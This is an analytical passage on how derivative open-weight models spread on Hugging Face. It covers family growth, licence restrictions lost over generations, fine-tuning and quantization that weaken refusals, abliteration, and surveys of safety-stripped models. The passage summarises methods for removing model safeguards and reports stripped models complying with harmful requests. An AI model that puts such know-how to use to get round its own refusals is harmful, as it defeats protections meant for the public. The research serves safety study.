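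Automated downloads may still influence people's choices. Wu and colleagues point out that users can sort the Hub's models by downloads or likes, so models with high counts are easier to find. A model that programs fetch millions of times a day appears near the top of the list, where a developer may pick it for a new program, which then fetches it too. In this way, downloads that began without any preference for popular models could produce real preferential attachment.

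Wu and colleagues also trained a program to recognise popular models from their documentation, files and other features, without using download counts. Given one model from the most downloaded 10% and one from the bottom 80%, it ranked them correctly about 86% of the time. This suggests that lasting differences between models affect their popularity, though some of the features, such as whether a demonstration app uses the model, may be results of popularity.

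A cleaner test would be possible if a widely used program changed its default model. If the old model's downloads fell sharply within days while its likes and new derivatives continued as before, most of its downloads had come from the program. If people were copying one another, developers who don't use the program should also start building derivatives of the new default, and should build more of them than of an equally good model that wasn't made the default.

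## Most derivatives have no descendants and hold attention for weeks

Most derivatives never become leading models, which themselves lose their place within a few years. In the network that Wei and colleagues built, only about 29,000 of some 653,000 derivatives had children, meaning derivatives of their own. If the average derivative has less than one child (a reproduction number R below 1), stripped models will persist as a type only if people keep stripping other models.

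### Wide families with few generations

Laufer and colleagues measured the shape of each family by its structural virality, the average number of links between two of its members. In a family of 100, the average is just under 2 if every derivative comes directly from the base model, and about 34 if each model comes from the one before it. Many families on the Hub scored low, so they consist largely of direct derivatives of one model, but others branch considerably. A few models are nearly 40 generations from the start of their family.

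*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* found that 79% of models belong to groups of siblings without children. The shape of a family depends on what its models do. More than 96% of vision models are one step from the root of their family, compared with 55% of language models. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had more children than any other model in Laufer and colleagues' data, but its family has a simple, uniform structure because people mostly modify it with adapters. Developers merge language models about 35 times as often as vision models, which adds generations. Merged language models have 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by the downloads of their descendants.

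Laufer and colleagues plotted the growth of the ten largest families and found S-shaped curves, with slow growth, then fast, then slow again. Preferential attachment alone wouldn't produce the final slowdown while the Hub was still growing fast, so the curves are some evidence that interest in a base model fades with age. They don't show why it fades, because a family's total size follows an S-shaped curve whenever its monthly additions rise and later fall.

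### How many fine-tunes a fine-tune produces

Laufer and colleagues don't report R, but their counts of small family patterns make it possible to calculate R for fine-tunes. These counts leave out merges, adapters and quantizations, so every fine-tune has a single parent. The counts include 191,072 links between a parent and a child, 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four.

Each link belongs to one fine-tune, so there are 191,072 fine-tunes. Each chain of three ends in a fine-tune whose parent is also a fine-tune. The 191,072 therefore have 40,922 direct descendants, an average of 0.21 each, and those 40,922 have 10,965, an average of 0.27 each. On these figures, 100 fine-tunes made directly from a base model lead to only about 27 later ones across all generations.

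Such a process can't produce chains of 40 generations. If each generation is 27% as large as the one before, the expected number of models in the fortieth is far below one trillionth. The long chains more likely come from developers who upload each stage of their work as a new model, or from repeated merging.

The average number of fine-tunes made from each fine-tune would be below 1 in any snapshot, because every fine-tune of a fine-tune is also counted as a fine-tune. But if most fine-tunes came from other fine-tunes, the average would be above 0.5, and it is only 0.21.

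### Why a few models still have thousands of children

The same data contain 119,795,843 pairs of siblings among 191,072 fine-tunes. Each pair adds one sibling to each of two fine-tunes, so the average fine-tune has about 1,254 siblings (2 × 119,795,843 / 191,072). The average parent has far fewer children than this, because the average over fine-tunes counts each parent once for every child it has. For example, if one model has 99 fine-tunes and another has one, the average parent has 50 children, but the average fine-tune has about 97 siblings.

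Laufer and colleagues also counted about 193 billion sets of three siblings. A model with k fine-tunes accounts for k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6 of these, so no model can have more than about 10,500 fine-tunes. The ratio of sibling triples to sibling pairs implies that the most popular parent has at least 4,800.

Fine-tunes have an R of 0.21 while a few base models have thousands of children because people use the two differently. A base model from a large company suits many purposes and works with common software. A model fine-tuned to translate Filipino is a poor starting point for legal work, and most adapters and quantizations are finished products. A family therefore grows mainly because developers keep returning to its base model, and once they stop, its existing derivatives lead to few new models.

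A few fine-tunes, however, have many children. In 11,847,103 of the sibling pairs, the shared parent is a fine-tune. The average fine-tune of a fine-tune therefore has 579 siblings, and at least one fine-tune must have 580 or more children. Some of these parents are probably chat versions that a company fine-tuned from its own base model. Such versions count as derivatives if they name their parent. Without these company models, R for the work of outside developers would be lower than 0.21.

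Fine-tunes with many siblings also tend to have fewer children of their own. When a fine-tune is made from another fine-tune, the parent has 487 siblings on average, according to the counts of "uncles" in the data. If the numbers of siblings and children were unrelated, it would have about 1,254, the average for all fine-tunes. The members of large families may compete with each other, which is Liu's explanation for their low downloads. It may also be that students do their exercises with a few well-known base models, and nobody builds on the results.

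### Young models and missing links

The figure of 0.21 underestimates how many fine-tunes a fine-tune will eventually produce, partly because many models in the snapshot were new. The Hub had doubled in size in eleven months, so about half its models were less than a year old.

If the population grows at a steady rate g, and the waits between a parent and its child follow an exponential distribution with mean w, a snapshot gives R/(1 + gw) instead of R. Doubling in eleven months means that g is 0.063 per month, so correcting for an average wait of six months would raise R from 0.21 to 0.30. The models' youth alone could reduce a true R of 1 to 0.21 only if the average wait were nearly five years, longer than the Hub had been logging creation dates.

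Missing parent tags have a larger effect, because a chain of three models shows up only if two tags are present. If uploaders named half of all parents, at random, the data would show half of the links but only a quarter of the chains, and the measured R would be half the true one. Jewitt and colleagues found a parent tag on 29.6% of models, so the correction depends on how many of the untagged models are derivatives. The table assumes that people who upload fine-tunes omit the tag as often as everyone else.

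| Share of untagged models that are derivatives | R for fine-tunes | R with an average wait of six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Half | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| All | 0.72 | 1.00 |

R can reach 1 only if there are no untagged base models, which is impossible. Some uploaders name the root of the family instead of the direct parent, which makes second-generation models look like first-generation ones. The table doesn't correct for this, so the true R is higher. Developers who publish every stage of their own work inflate R, even when no one else has taken an interest in it.

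For language models, R could be much closer to 1. If 45% of them are more than one step from the root, the average derivative has about 0.45 children, counting adapters, merges and quantizations as well as fine-tunes. Correcting for missing tags and for models too new to have had many children could raise that figure above 1. The estimate covers only part of the documented Hub. But most discussion of stripped models concerns language models, so the lower figure for all fine-tunes may not apply to stripped models.

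### Discussion that fades within weeks

Each model on the Hub has a community tab where users can post comments and propose changes. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) covers this activity for 1,122,334 models from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 94,997 of them, or 8.5%, had any comments or proposed changes.

Activity lasted 43.49 days on average, and the average model had about two participants. These averages must refer to the 8.5%, because averaging over all the models would give less than one message each. Most of the discussed models were active for much less than 43 days. Choksi and colleagues note that stray users and bots lengthen the average, for instance if a single automated message arrives two years after the last real one.

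Among models with at least 100 days of activity, comments fell steeply for about 50 days after the first message and then stayed low. Part of the early peak is built into the method, since every record starts with a message. For each model with ten or more participants, the trend was also measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if activity rises every week and −1 if it falls every week. Models with more than 100 participants consistently scored below −0.3. Larger communities declined more clearly than small ones, whereas popular open-source software projects usually last longer. Small communities may have had too little activity for a decline to be visible.

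Meanwhile, comments across the Hub rose almost ninefold between the first and last three months of the data, and new releases rose fifteenfold. Comments per discussed model hardly changed, so the number of models under discussion must have risen about eightfold, roughly half as much as releases. A new model had therefore become considerably less likely to be discussed at all.

Choksi and colleagues argue that users form "nomadic" communities, which gather around one new release and then leave for the next. Their main example is models tagged MLX, the name of Apple's software for running AI on its computers. Discussion of each model soon died down, but new releases kept setting off fresh bursts. They found similar patterns for image generation, art, finance, role-playing and models marked "Not-For-All-Audiences", a label for adult or otherwise sensitive content. Role-playing and adult content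 are common reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse, so this kind of audience could sustain interest in such models as a group while abandoning each one. But discussion would follow the same pattern if different people came for each release, so confirming that communities move would require following individual accounts from model to model.

Developers also seem to move on to newer models. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (Vake, Šinik and colleagues, 2025) examines models submitted to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face site that ranked language models by their scores on standard tests. When a popular developer released a new base model, much of the experimentation switched to it. Releases of Llama and Mistral models caused the largest shifts, while Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi received much less attention. Vake and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the popularity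 of the source. Their evidence comes from a competitive group in which about 200 of 1,829 authors produced half of the models. People competing for a high rank have more reason than most to start from the newest base. If other developers behave similarly, a derivative has only a short time to attract children before interest shifts to newer base models. The average wait for a child would then be short, and including young derivatives would have little effect on the estimate of R.

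### What discussion shows about use

Discussion is a poor measure of how many people use a model. In the cleaned download logs, about 45% of models had at least 200 downloads by August 2025, while only 8.5% had any discussion by the end of 2024. Even allowing for the different dates, most models with a few hundred downloads had no discussion.

Choksi and colleagues observed that many comments come from people having trouble running the model. Someone whose copy works has no reason to post, and a later user with the same problem may find the answer in an old thread. Comments on a model could therefore die down after 50 days because people had solved its problems, while its use continued or grew. The number of comments also depends on who answers them. One Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments on the page of OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper-large-v2.

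Much of the conversation takes place outside the Hub, on the chat service Discord and on forums such as Reddit's r/LocalLlama. A model's Hub page may be used only to download the files, especially if its fans already have their own meeting place.

Unlike an automated download, discussion of a model shows that someone was interested in it on a particular day. It is a reasonable guide to when public excitement about the model ends.

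### How often repositories disappear

Few studies have measured deletion, and the available figures differ widely. Rahman and colleagues reported an average of 779 deletions a day in the summer of 2025, about 0.04% of the models then on the Hub. At that rate, 14% of models would be deleted within a year if all were equally likely to be deleted. The daily average is believable because uploads minus deletions come to about 3,060 models a day, close to the Hub's known growth.

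*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found a far lower rate of disappearance. Of 52,227 language models listed in March 2024, 95 (0.2%) returned a "not found" error by the end of the study. At 0.04% a day, that many would have disappeared in less than five days.

The two results are compatible if people mostly delete models soon after uploading them. There was about one deletion for every five uploads in the summer of 2025, and many of the deleted models may have been failed experiments or mistakes. The 52,227 models were a more settled group, since the study required an identifiable base model and a known size, and many had been online for some time. If so, a derivative that stays online for its first weeks will probably stay online for years. The evidence is indirect, though, because the two measurements are more than a year apart.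 A better study would check every month which of one week's uploads were still online.

A model's page can disappear without the model being deleted. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) tried to copy 63,182 repositories over two days in August 2022 and failed with 186 (0.3%), which it attributed to owners renaming their repositories in the meantime. That is more than the 95 that disappeared during the entire language-model study, so renaming alone could account for a large part of such small losses. An owner can also make a repository private, which hides it from the public but keeps the files.

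Conversely, a page can stay online while the model on it changes. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* reports that owners frequently update weight files without changing the version in the name. Vake and colleagues found leaderboard entries with the same name but different scores, because developers had replaced one model with another. A repository's history normally records such changes, but someone who downloads the latest version may get different weights than earlier users tested. A stripped model could in principle replace an ordinary one, and a count of surviving pages wouldn't detect it.

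### Ignored models and deleted ones

An ignored model stays online, so people can resume using it at once, for example if the developer of a popular program makes it the default. Choksi and colleagues found that discussion of a model rarely if ever returns to its first peak, so large revivals seem uncommon.

Deletion is harder to undo, and archives made for research may not help. The August 2022 archive stores 63,182 repositories in about 20 gigabytes, an average of a third of a megabyte each, which is enough for documentation and change history but far too little for the weights of most models.

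Whether a deleted model survives therefore depends on whether someone saved the weights, which is more likely if it was popular. People also share saved copies. For example, when Meta turned down requests for access to Llama 3, users on the model's page directed each other to re-uploaded weights. If hardly anyone downloaded a model, the Hub may hold the only copy apart from its maker's, and deleting the page could remove the model for good.

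Losing a parent model can also affect models that are still online. After the original page of Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared, 3,038 references to it on the Hub pointed to a missing page, and new users of its adapters had to find a re-uploaded copy of the model before they could use them.

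## What a derivative inherits from its parent

A derivative can stay available after its parent's page is gone, but it may not keep its parent's safeguards. Developers of open-weight models rely mainly on a licence that forbids certain uses, such as surveillance or writing malware, and on training the model to refuse harmful requests. The tendency to refuse is part of the weights, so copies keep it unless something changes it. The licence is a text in the repository, so users of a derivative see it only if whoever published the derivative included it.

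### Terms of use that nobody repeats

*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines how often publishers do so, using 2,142,823 repositories collected from the Hub in October 2025. The researchers used tags and the text of model cards to find 1,033,781 links between parents and derivatives. A program then searched each model's licence for bans on harmful uses. In a test on 200 licences, it caught 81 of the 89 that contained such bans and wrongly flagged three others.

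One study traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 base models with restrictive licences, up to ten generations away. The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved every 1.31 generations. At that rate, 59% of children still show a restriction, as do 35% of grandchildren and 20% of great-grandchildren.

Xu and colleagues also calculated what share of descendants an outsider could audit. A model counts as auditable if it and all its ancestors have recognisable licences and no conflict between merged parents remains unresolved. The share was 0.38 after one generation and 0.09 after seven, but it was sometimes above 0.5 between the second and fourth. Perhaps people who build on someone else's derivative document their work better than the many who fine-tune a famous base model once.

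The auditable share, 38%, is lower than the 59% from the fitted curve partly because it counts each model once, while the curve counts a model once for every line of descent that leads to it.

The paper emphasises what it calls a governance horizon of seven generations, the point at which at least 80% of models can't be audited. Few models are that far from their base, so the first generation matters more, and 62% of its models already can't be audited. The study also left out repositories that users need permission to open. Meta has restricted access to Llama 3 this way, so some important sources of restricted models may be missing.

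A parent model's licence may still be legally binding if nobody repeats it with the derivative, as Xu and colleagues point out, but the public evidence that it applies disappears.

Publishers also replace licences. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parents and children on 320,065 links and found that they differed on about 48,000 (14.98%). They then ranked the licences to best match the direction of these changes. The ranking begins with the licences for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, which restrict use, and ends mostly with permissive licences and with copyleft ones, which require derivatives to keep the same terms. Any best-fitting ranking would match more than half of the changes, but this one matched 84%.

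Some of these changes appear to break the original terms. Gemma's licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. But when a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's restrictions on use.

Licence replacement alone can't explain how quickly restrictions disappear. If publishers replaced 15% of licences in each generation and nothing else happened, 61% of great-grandchildren would still have the original licence, about three times the share with a visible restriction in the other study. The comparison is rough, because restrictive licences are probably replaced more often than average, but it suggests that most of the loss comes from publishers who state no licence.

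Model cards also become shorter from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". If the software that writes the card doesn't copy the parent's terms, they disappear without anyone deciding to drop them.

### Software packages and possible remedies

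For comparison, Xu and colleagues examined PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software, where packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form. They started from packages under the GPL, a strict copyleft licence, and scored the licences of packages that depend on them, directly or indirectly, from 0 for permissive to 1 for strict. The average fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth.

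They conclude that the collapse on the Hub comes from how people reuse models, not from openness in general. The comparison with PyPI doesn't establish this, because it excludes packages without a recognisable licence, and missing licences are the main cause of the collapse on the Hub. Strictness also drops slightly more after the first step on PyPI than on the Hub's fitted curve. The real difference is that strictness then levels off on PyPI but not on the Hub.

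The paper also simulates what would happen if Hugging Face filled in missing licences. Under one rule, a model without a licence inherits the strictest terms among its ancestors. This fails when no ancestor has stated any terms. Under a second rule, mandatory declaration, every model must have a licence, and the platform treats a model with nothing to inherit as restricted. The table shows the average number of generations before the auditable share falls to 20% or less.

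| Share of missing licences the platform acts on | Inherited terms | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | over 30 | over 30 |

The 19.8 figure is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated results ranged from 8 generations to more than 30. Part of the advantage of mandatory declaration also comes from its default, since a model that the platform marks as restricted counts as auditable even if its maker never intended any restriction. Neither rule affects what people do with a model, so someone who publishes a stripped model can declare a restrictive licence and ignore it.

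### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals by accident

A derivative inherits its parent's refusals without anyone having to restate them, but further training can weaken them. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023. According to a 2024 summary by the AI institute Stanford HAI, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples made ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat respond to most harmful requests. Fine-tuning on several popular datasets with no harmful content also made models comply with such requests significantly more often.

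Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models using five harmless datasets. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The damage depended heavily on the type of data. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 adapters that Cao and colleagues trained on it for the seven main models. A similar collection called Dolly did so in 18 of 21, and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. Mathematics problems and medical questions mostly had little effect, although the mathematics raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Llama-3.1-8B, which had originally refused to explain how to rob a bank,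 began to do so after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples but still refused after training on the same amount of mathematics.

Fine-tuning all the weights weakened safeguards more than training an adapter did. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After training on the three instruction datasets, this rose to between 34% and 59% with adapters and between 54% and 84% with full fine-tuning. Repeated runs with the same model and data also differed by chance, by up to 26 points. The overall figure of 84 out of 138 can't be applied to the Hub, because it depends on the choice of datasets.

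Commercial data can have the same effect. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* trained chat models on 5,000 pairs of real customer-support messages about bookings. The average rate of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits, and it fell most when the messages contained personal data.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether their fine-tunes could still recognise a harmful request. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tunes. At the end of the request, the probes worked as well in all 138 fine-tunes as in the originals. But just before the answer began, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk, typically to 38% of its original size in fine-tunes with weakened refusals and to 87% in the others.

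The weakened models therefore still contain the information that a request is harmful but refuse less often. A probe can't show whether a model uses that information. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that produces refusals, and suggests that this is also why refusals can be recovered.

### Mixed results from published models

Published derivatives can be more or less safe than their parents. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found large changes in both directions. The same model often improved on one safety test and got worse on another. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven were safer, and the average difference was too small to distinguish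 from chance.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested eight public models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Meta's small chat model. On safety, the eight averaged 4.9 points below the chat model. But one of them is the model Meta started from when it trained the chat model, so it isn't a derivative. The other seven averaged 3.1 points below the chat model, and one of those scored 6.2 points above it.

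Those seven include a model whose maker deliberately removed its refusals. It lost only 1.9 points, less than a model fine-tuned to write code. Either the removal hardly worked or the test doesn't detect it well, so small differences in this audit don't mean much. Han and Takahashi also chose mainly well-documented models, whose makers may be more careful than most.

The laboratory studies probably find larger losses because they start with chat models that mostly refuse harmful requests and then train them on data without refusals. Published fine-tunes are more varied, since some makers include safety examples and others start from a model that was never trained to refuse. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that the medical model Meditron-7B, which had no instruction training, refused only 10.2% of harmful medical requests, while the highest rate among the five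 models tested was 74.9%. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a derivative lost safeguards unless someone has tested its parent too.

### Quantized copies and merges

Quantization should preserve refusals better than fine-tuning because it involves no further training, but whether it does depends on the method. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six small language models. In the GGUF format, no version with 4 or more bits per weight changed the refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, according to the AI model that judged the answers. At 2 bits, the largest change was 16.4 points.

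Two other 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, did much more damage. In seven of the eleven models quantized with them, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points, while text quality stayed about the same or improved. A publisher who checked only text quality would have approved all seven. Kadadekar couldn't find an internal measurement that reliably identified the affected models. None of the models had more than about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

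*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that other studies disagree even about the direction of the effect. The paper itself found some clear changes in 4-bit versions but none in 8-bit versions. It also cites work by Razan and Shivam in which the refusals that were lost had been the weakest in the original model. Some methods use sample text while compressing a model, and *Q-resafe* (2025) found that this text significantly affected safety with one such method.

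Most quantized copies for home use therefore probably refuse about as often as their parents, as long as they use GGUF with at least 4 bits.

Merges are harder to predict, because one parent may refuse harmful requests while the other doesn't. Researchers have also combined weights to try to repair safeguards. RESTA, a method that Han and Takahashi tested against their own, adds weight changes associated with safety to a fine-tuned model. Merging with a stripped model could instead weaken safeguards, by an amount that would depend on the proportions and the merging method. Finding out how often this happens would require comparing published merges with each of their parents.

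### Children of a stripped model

Abliteration, a popular way to strip a model of its safeguards, finds the pattern of internal activity that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers, then edits the weights to suppress that pattern. The result is an ordinary set of weights. Anyone who quantizes it starts with a model that rarely refuses, and nothing in quantization would train the copy to refuse again.

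People repackage stripped models in large numbers. Sokhansanj (*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2025) found that more than half of the safety-modified models he identified were in GGUF format. This is indirect evidence that the change survives repackaging, since users would have little reason to want these copies if they refused requests like the original.

There is no obvious reason why a fine-tune of a stripped model would learn to refuse unless its training data contained refusals. The closest experiment is in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which trained safe behaviour back into an abliterated version of Llama 3 8B. Four of the repaired models then received further training on 400 harmless conversations, and all four lost their new safeguards. On a scale where higher scores mean more harmful answers, one went from 0.09 to 0.83 and another from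 0.08 to 0.91. Meta's original chat model stayed at 0.12 after the same training.

The paper suggests that the repair was only a small change to the weights, which further training could easily override, but it didn't test this. The result also shows that harmless data doesn't always damage the original refusals. The Llama model that Cao and colleagues trained on Alpaca was a slightly later version, and they used four times as many examples.

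A more direct test would be to fine-tune a stripped model and its original on the same data, then compare their refusals. Existing surveys can't replace this test. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), for example, identifies uncensored models with a program that uses each model's links to other models and datasets. If many of the uncensored models it found have uncensored parents, that may partly reflect how the program classified them.

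### Restoring refusals

Several research groups have developed ways to repair derivatives. Han and Takahashi measure how the original chat model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, then turn that difference into a small adapter. The adapter requires no training, and the same one works on many fine-tunes of that model. In the Llama group, it raised safety scores by 8.5 points on average, more than the 4.9 points the fine-tunes had lost. It also raised safety in a group of Qwen models, but there refusals of harmless requests rose more, or general ability fell more, than in the Llama group.

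An organisation that wants to use a stranger's fine-tune could load such an adapter as a precaution, and could remove it just as easily. Someone who chose a stripped model because it doesn't refuse has no reason to load one. These tools may therefore reduce accidental losses of safeguards without affecting deliberate ones much. The published tests measure how well the repairs work, not how often anyone applies them, so it is unclear how many publishers use them.

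### What neglect can and can't undo

Some safeguards may be harder to remove than refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to filter dangerous material out of a model's original training data. Leaving out an entire scientific field, such as the parts of biology relevant to weapons, seems to produce a more durable safeguard. A derivative also lacks that knowledge unless fine-tuning adds it, and fine-tuning a model for role-play is unlikely to teach it virology. Filtering works less well for general tendencies such as toxicity, and one attempt to apply it to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues also warn that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

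Written terms disappear if a publisher just leaves a field blank, and most direct descendants of restricted models already lack the evidence an auditor would need. Refusals are more durable, but ordinary fine-tuning often weakens them unintentionally, as do some kinds of quantization. How much they weaken is hard to predict, so someone who wants a model that reliably answers everything has good reason to remove its refusals on purpose.

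Once someone has removed a model's refusals, later publishers can quantize the model or fine-tune it on ordinary data without restoring the refusals or even knowing that they were removed. If these publishers also leave out the parent's name, a search for "uncensored" in model names or cards will miss their versions. The search will also miss models that lost their refusals by accident.

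## Surveys of safety-stripped models, 2025 and 2026

Testing every language model on the Hub for missing safeguards would take too long, because installing each one takes ten minutes or more. Surveys of stripped models therefore rely on names, tags and model cards. The three largest surveys report 3,471, 8,608 and 11,598 models. These totals differ mainly because the surveys count different things.

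### Three searches and three definitions

In September 2025, Sokhansanj searched the Hub for 18 terms, such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". He removed models that don't generate text, kept doubtful cases, and ended up with 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. His terms included "roleplay", which can describe a model for interactive fiction whose maker didn't alter its safeguards.

Lin, Li and colleagues had gathered 17,104 candidate models by July 2025 for *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Their program used the links between models and training datasets to classify 11,598 of the candidates as uncensored. More than nine tenths of the 17,104 came from a search for terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW", and none were found through the links, so the survey would usually have missed a stripped model with an innocuous name and model card.

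For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and listed everything published by 15 prolific producers. The survey covered repositories created between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of the 17,727 candidates, OpenAI's GPT-5 classified 3,471 as original stripped models, 8,164 as compressed copies, 547 as merges and 178 as datasets for removing safeguards, and rejected the rest.

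| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of data | September 2025 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| What counts | Text generator that matches a search term | Model without adequate safeguards, even if it never had any | Model whose safeguards someone deliberately weakened, or a copy of one |
| Who or what decided | Fixed rules | Program trained on labelled examples | GPT-5 |
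| Share of candidates rejected | Not reported | 32% | 30% |
| Models, including copies | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,182 |

10a Labs counted slightly more models than Lin and colleagues when copies and merges are included. Lin and colleagues' total includes 8,647 compressed versions of other models, which leaves 2,951 without them. Both surveys therefore found distinct stripped models numbering in the low thousands, and most of the repositories are copies.

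Sokhansanj did not check for models that matched a term but still had their safeguards. If about 30% of his 8,608 models had failed such a check, as in the other two surveys, about 6,000 would remain.

Lin and colleagues used the broadest definition of "uncensored". The most downloaded model they counted as uncensored is Mistral-7B, a base model with 20 million downloads that never had safeguards to remove. The ten most downloaded models account for 47% of all downloads in their survey, and five of these are base models, trained only to predict text. Their download figures are therefore a poor measure of how often stripped models are downloaded.

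The program agreed with human labels for about 99% of models in a test. But the test's uncensored examples came from a directory of uncensored models or had an "uncensored" tag, and the censored ones came from established organisations that described their safety training. Models with vague descriptions are harder to classify. The program wrongly classified one of Meta's small Llama models as uncensored because its model card included a warning about unpredictable output.

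10a Labs didn't check GPT-5's decisions against human judgement, so its error rate is unknown. Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to judge whether answers complied with harmful requests, and it agreed with him on 99.7% of 300 answers. That doesn't show how well it can tell from a model card whether someone stripped a model or merely repackaged it. If 5% of the supposed copies were really originals, there would be about 3,900 originals, and the average number of copies per original would fall from 2.4 to 2.0.

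All three surveys relied on names and model cards, so they miss stripped models whose names and cards don't mention the change, as well as copies that people share privately. Their totals also overlap, so adding them together would count many repositories two or three times.

### How often the models comply

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One unmodified model complied with 39%, and the other four averaged about 14%.

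He chose models that appeared to have been modified, favouring large and recent ones, so the 80% doesn't measure how many of the 8,608 lack safeguards. The requests also varied widely in seriousness, from help with drug synthesis or fraud to political material that Chinese rules restrict, such as a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty.

Lin and colleagues found a similar gap with different requests. The 84 uncensored models they tested answered 69% of harmful requests without a refusal, compared with 23% for 22 censored models. Compressed copies answered 68% and the uncensored models they came from 72%, so compression doesn't seem to restore safeguards, although the test included only 12 compressed models. In *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article about terrorist misuse of AI, two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

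Most models advertised as lacking safeguards therefore probably refuse far fewer harmful requests than ordinary models do, but some still refuse a substantial share. The three averages may differ as much because of the requests chosen as because of the models tested.

### Producers and redistributors

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers, which strip safeguards from models, and at least 1,011 redistributors, which repackage the stripped models. 24% of producers also redistribute. The company found no sign that the two groups coordinate. Redistributors take whatever producers have published, and some convert models that users request.

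Of the producers, 61% published a single stripped model. At the other end, 22 accounts produced 31% of all originals, or about 49 each.

Simon's rule predicts these numbers quite well if each producer counts as a family and each original as an item. With 1,055 producers and 3,471 originals, the chance p that the next original comes from a new producer is 0.30. The rule then predicts that 1/(2 − p), or 59%, of producers have one original, and that the top 22 producers have very roughly 25% to 35% of the originals.

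Under this rule, an account's chance of publishing the next stripped model is proportional to the number it has already published. This is plausible because someone who has stripped ten models has the skills and equipment to strip another. But some people may have been more active from the start, which could produce much the same distribution. In either case, the match concerns how much producers publish, not whether users prefer popular models.

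Redistribution is even more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 copies, and the largest alone made 36%. That account uses partly automated software and takes requests from the public. In Sokhansanj's data, which end six months earlier, it already had 1,593 repositories, or 18.5% of the total. The third-largest redistributor converts almost any model. Its 364 stripped copies are about 1.4% of its more than 26,000 models, although 10a Labs gives the share as 6%.

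### What an average of 2.4 copies hides

10a Labs reports that redistributors make an average of 2.4 repackaged copies per original, though few originals may be close to that average. One producer's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies by other accounts, or more than nine each, while the other 3,279 originals have about 6,400, or fewer than two each. One model that a commercial AI service commissioned has 73 copies.

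10a Labs doesn't report how many originals have no copies, which matters more for persistence than the average number of copies. An original with no copies may disappear if its maker deletes the page, while one more copy of a model that already has 72 adds almost nothing to that model's chance of survival.

The ratio also mixes periods. If somebody stripped a model in 2023 and a redistributor converted it in 2024, the survey counts the copy but not the original, which inflates the average by an unknown amount.

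10a Labs concludes that copying makes stripped models persist even if someone removes the originals. That is likely for models with copies in several accounts, but the survey didn't follow any models over time to test it. Copies also protect a model less if one account made them all, and three accounts made half of the total.

Copies on other sites offer better protection against removal from the Hub. Lin and colleagues searched five other model-sharing platforms for the same author and model names, and found 3,826 of their 11,598 uncensored models, or 33%. Some of these platforms routinely mirror popular models from the Hub, so the copies may exist even if nobody set out to preserve stripped models. A search by name would miss renamed copies, so 33% is a minimum for those five platforms.

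Copying does not make the population of stripped models self-sustaining. Compressed copies rarely have derivatives, so redistributors would eventually run out of new material if people stopped stripping new models. The survey counted 11,635 originals and copies, of which 8,164 are copies, so the average stripped model has about 0.7 copies. This is a reproduction number below 1, but any such count would give one, because the total includes the originals.

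### The rise after November 2025

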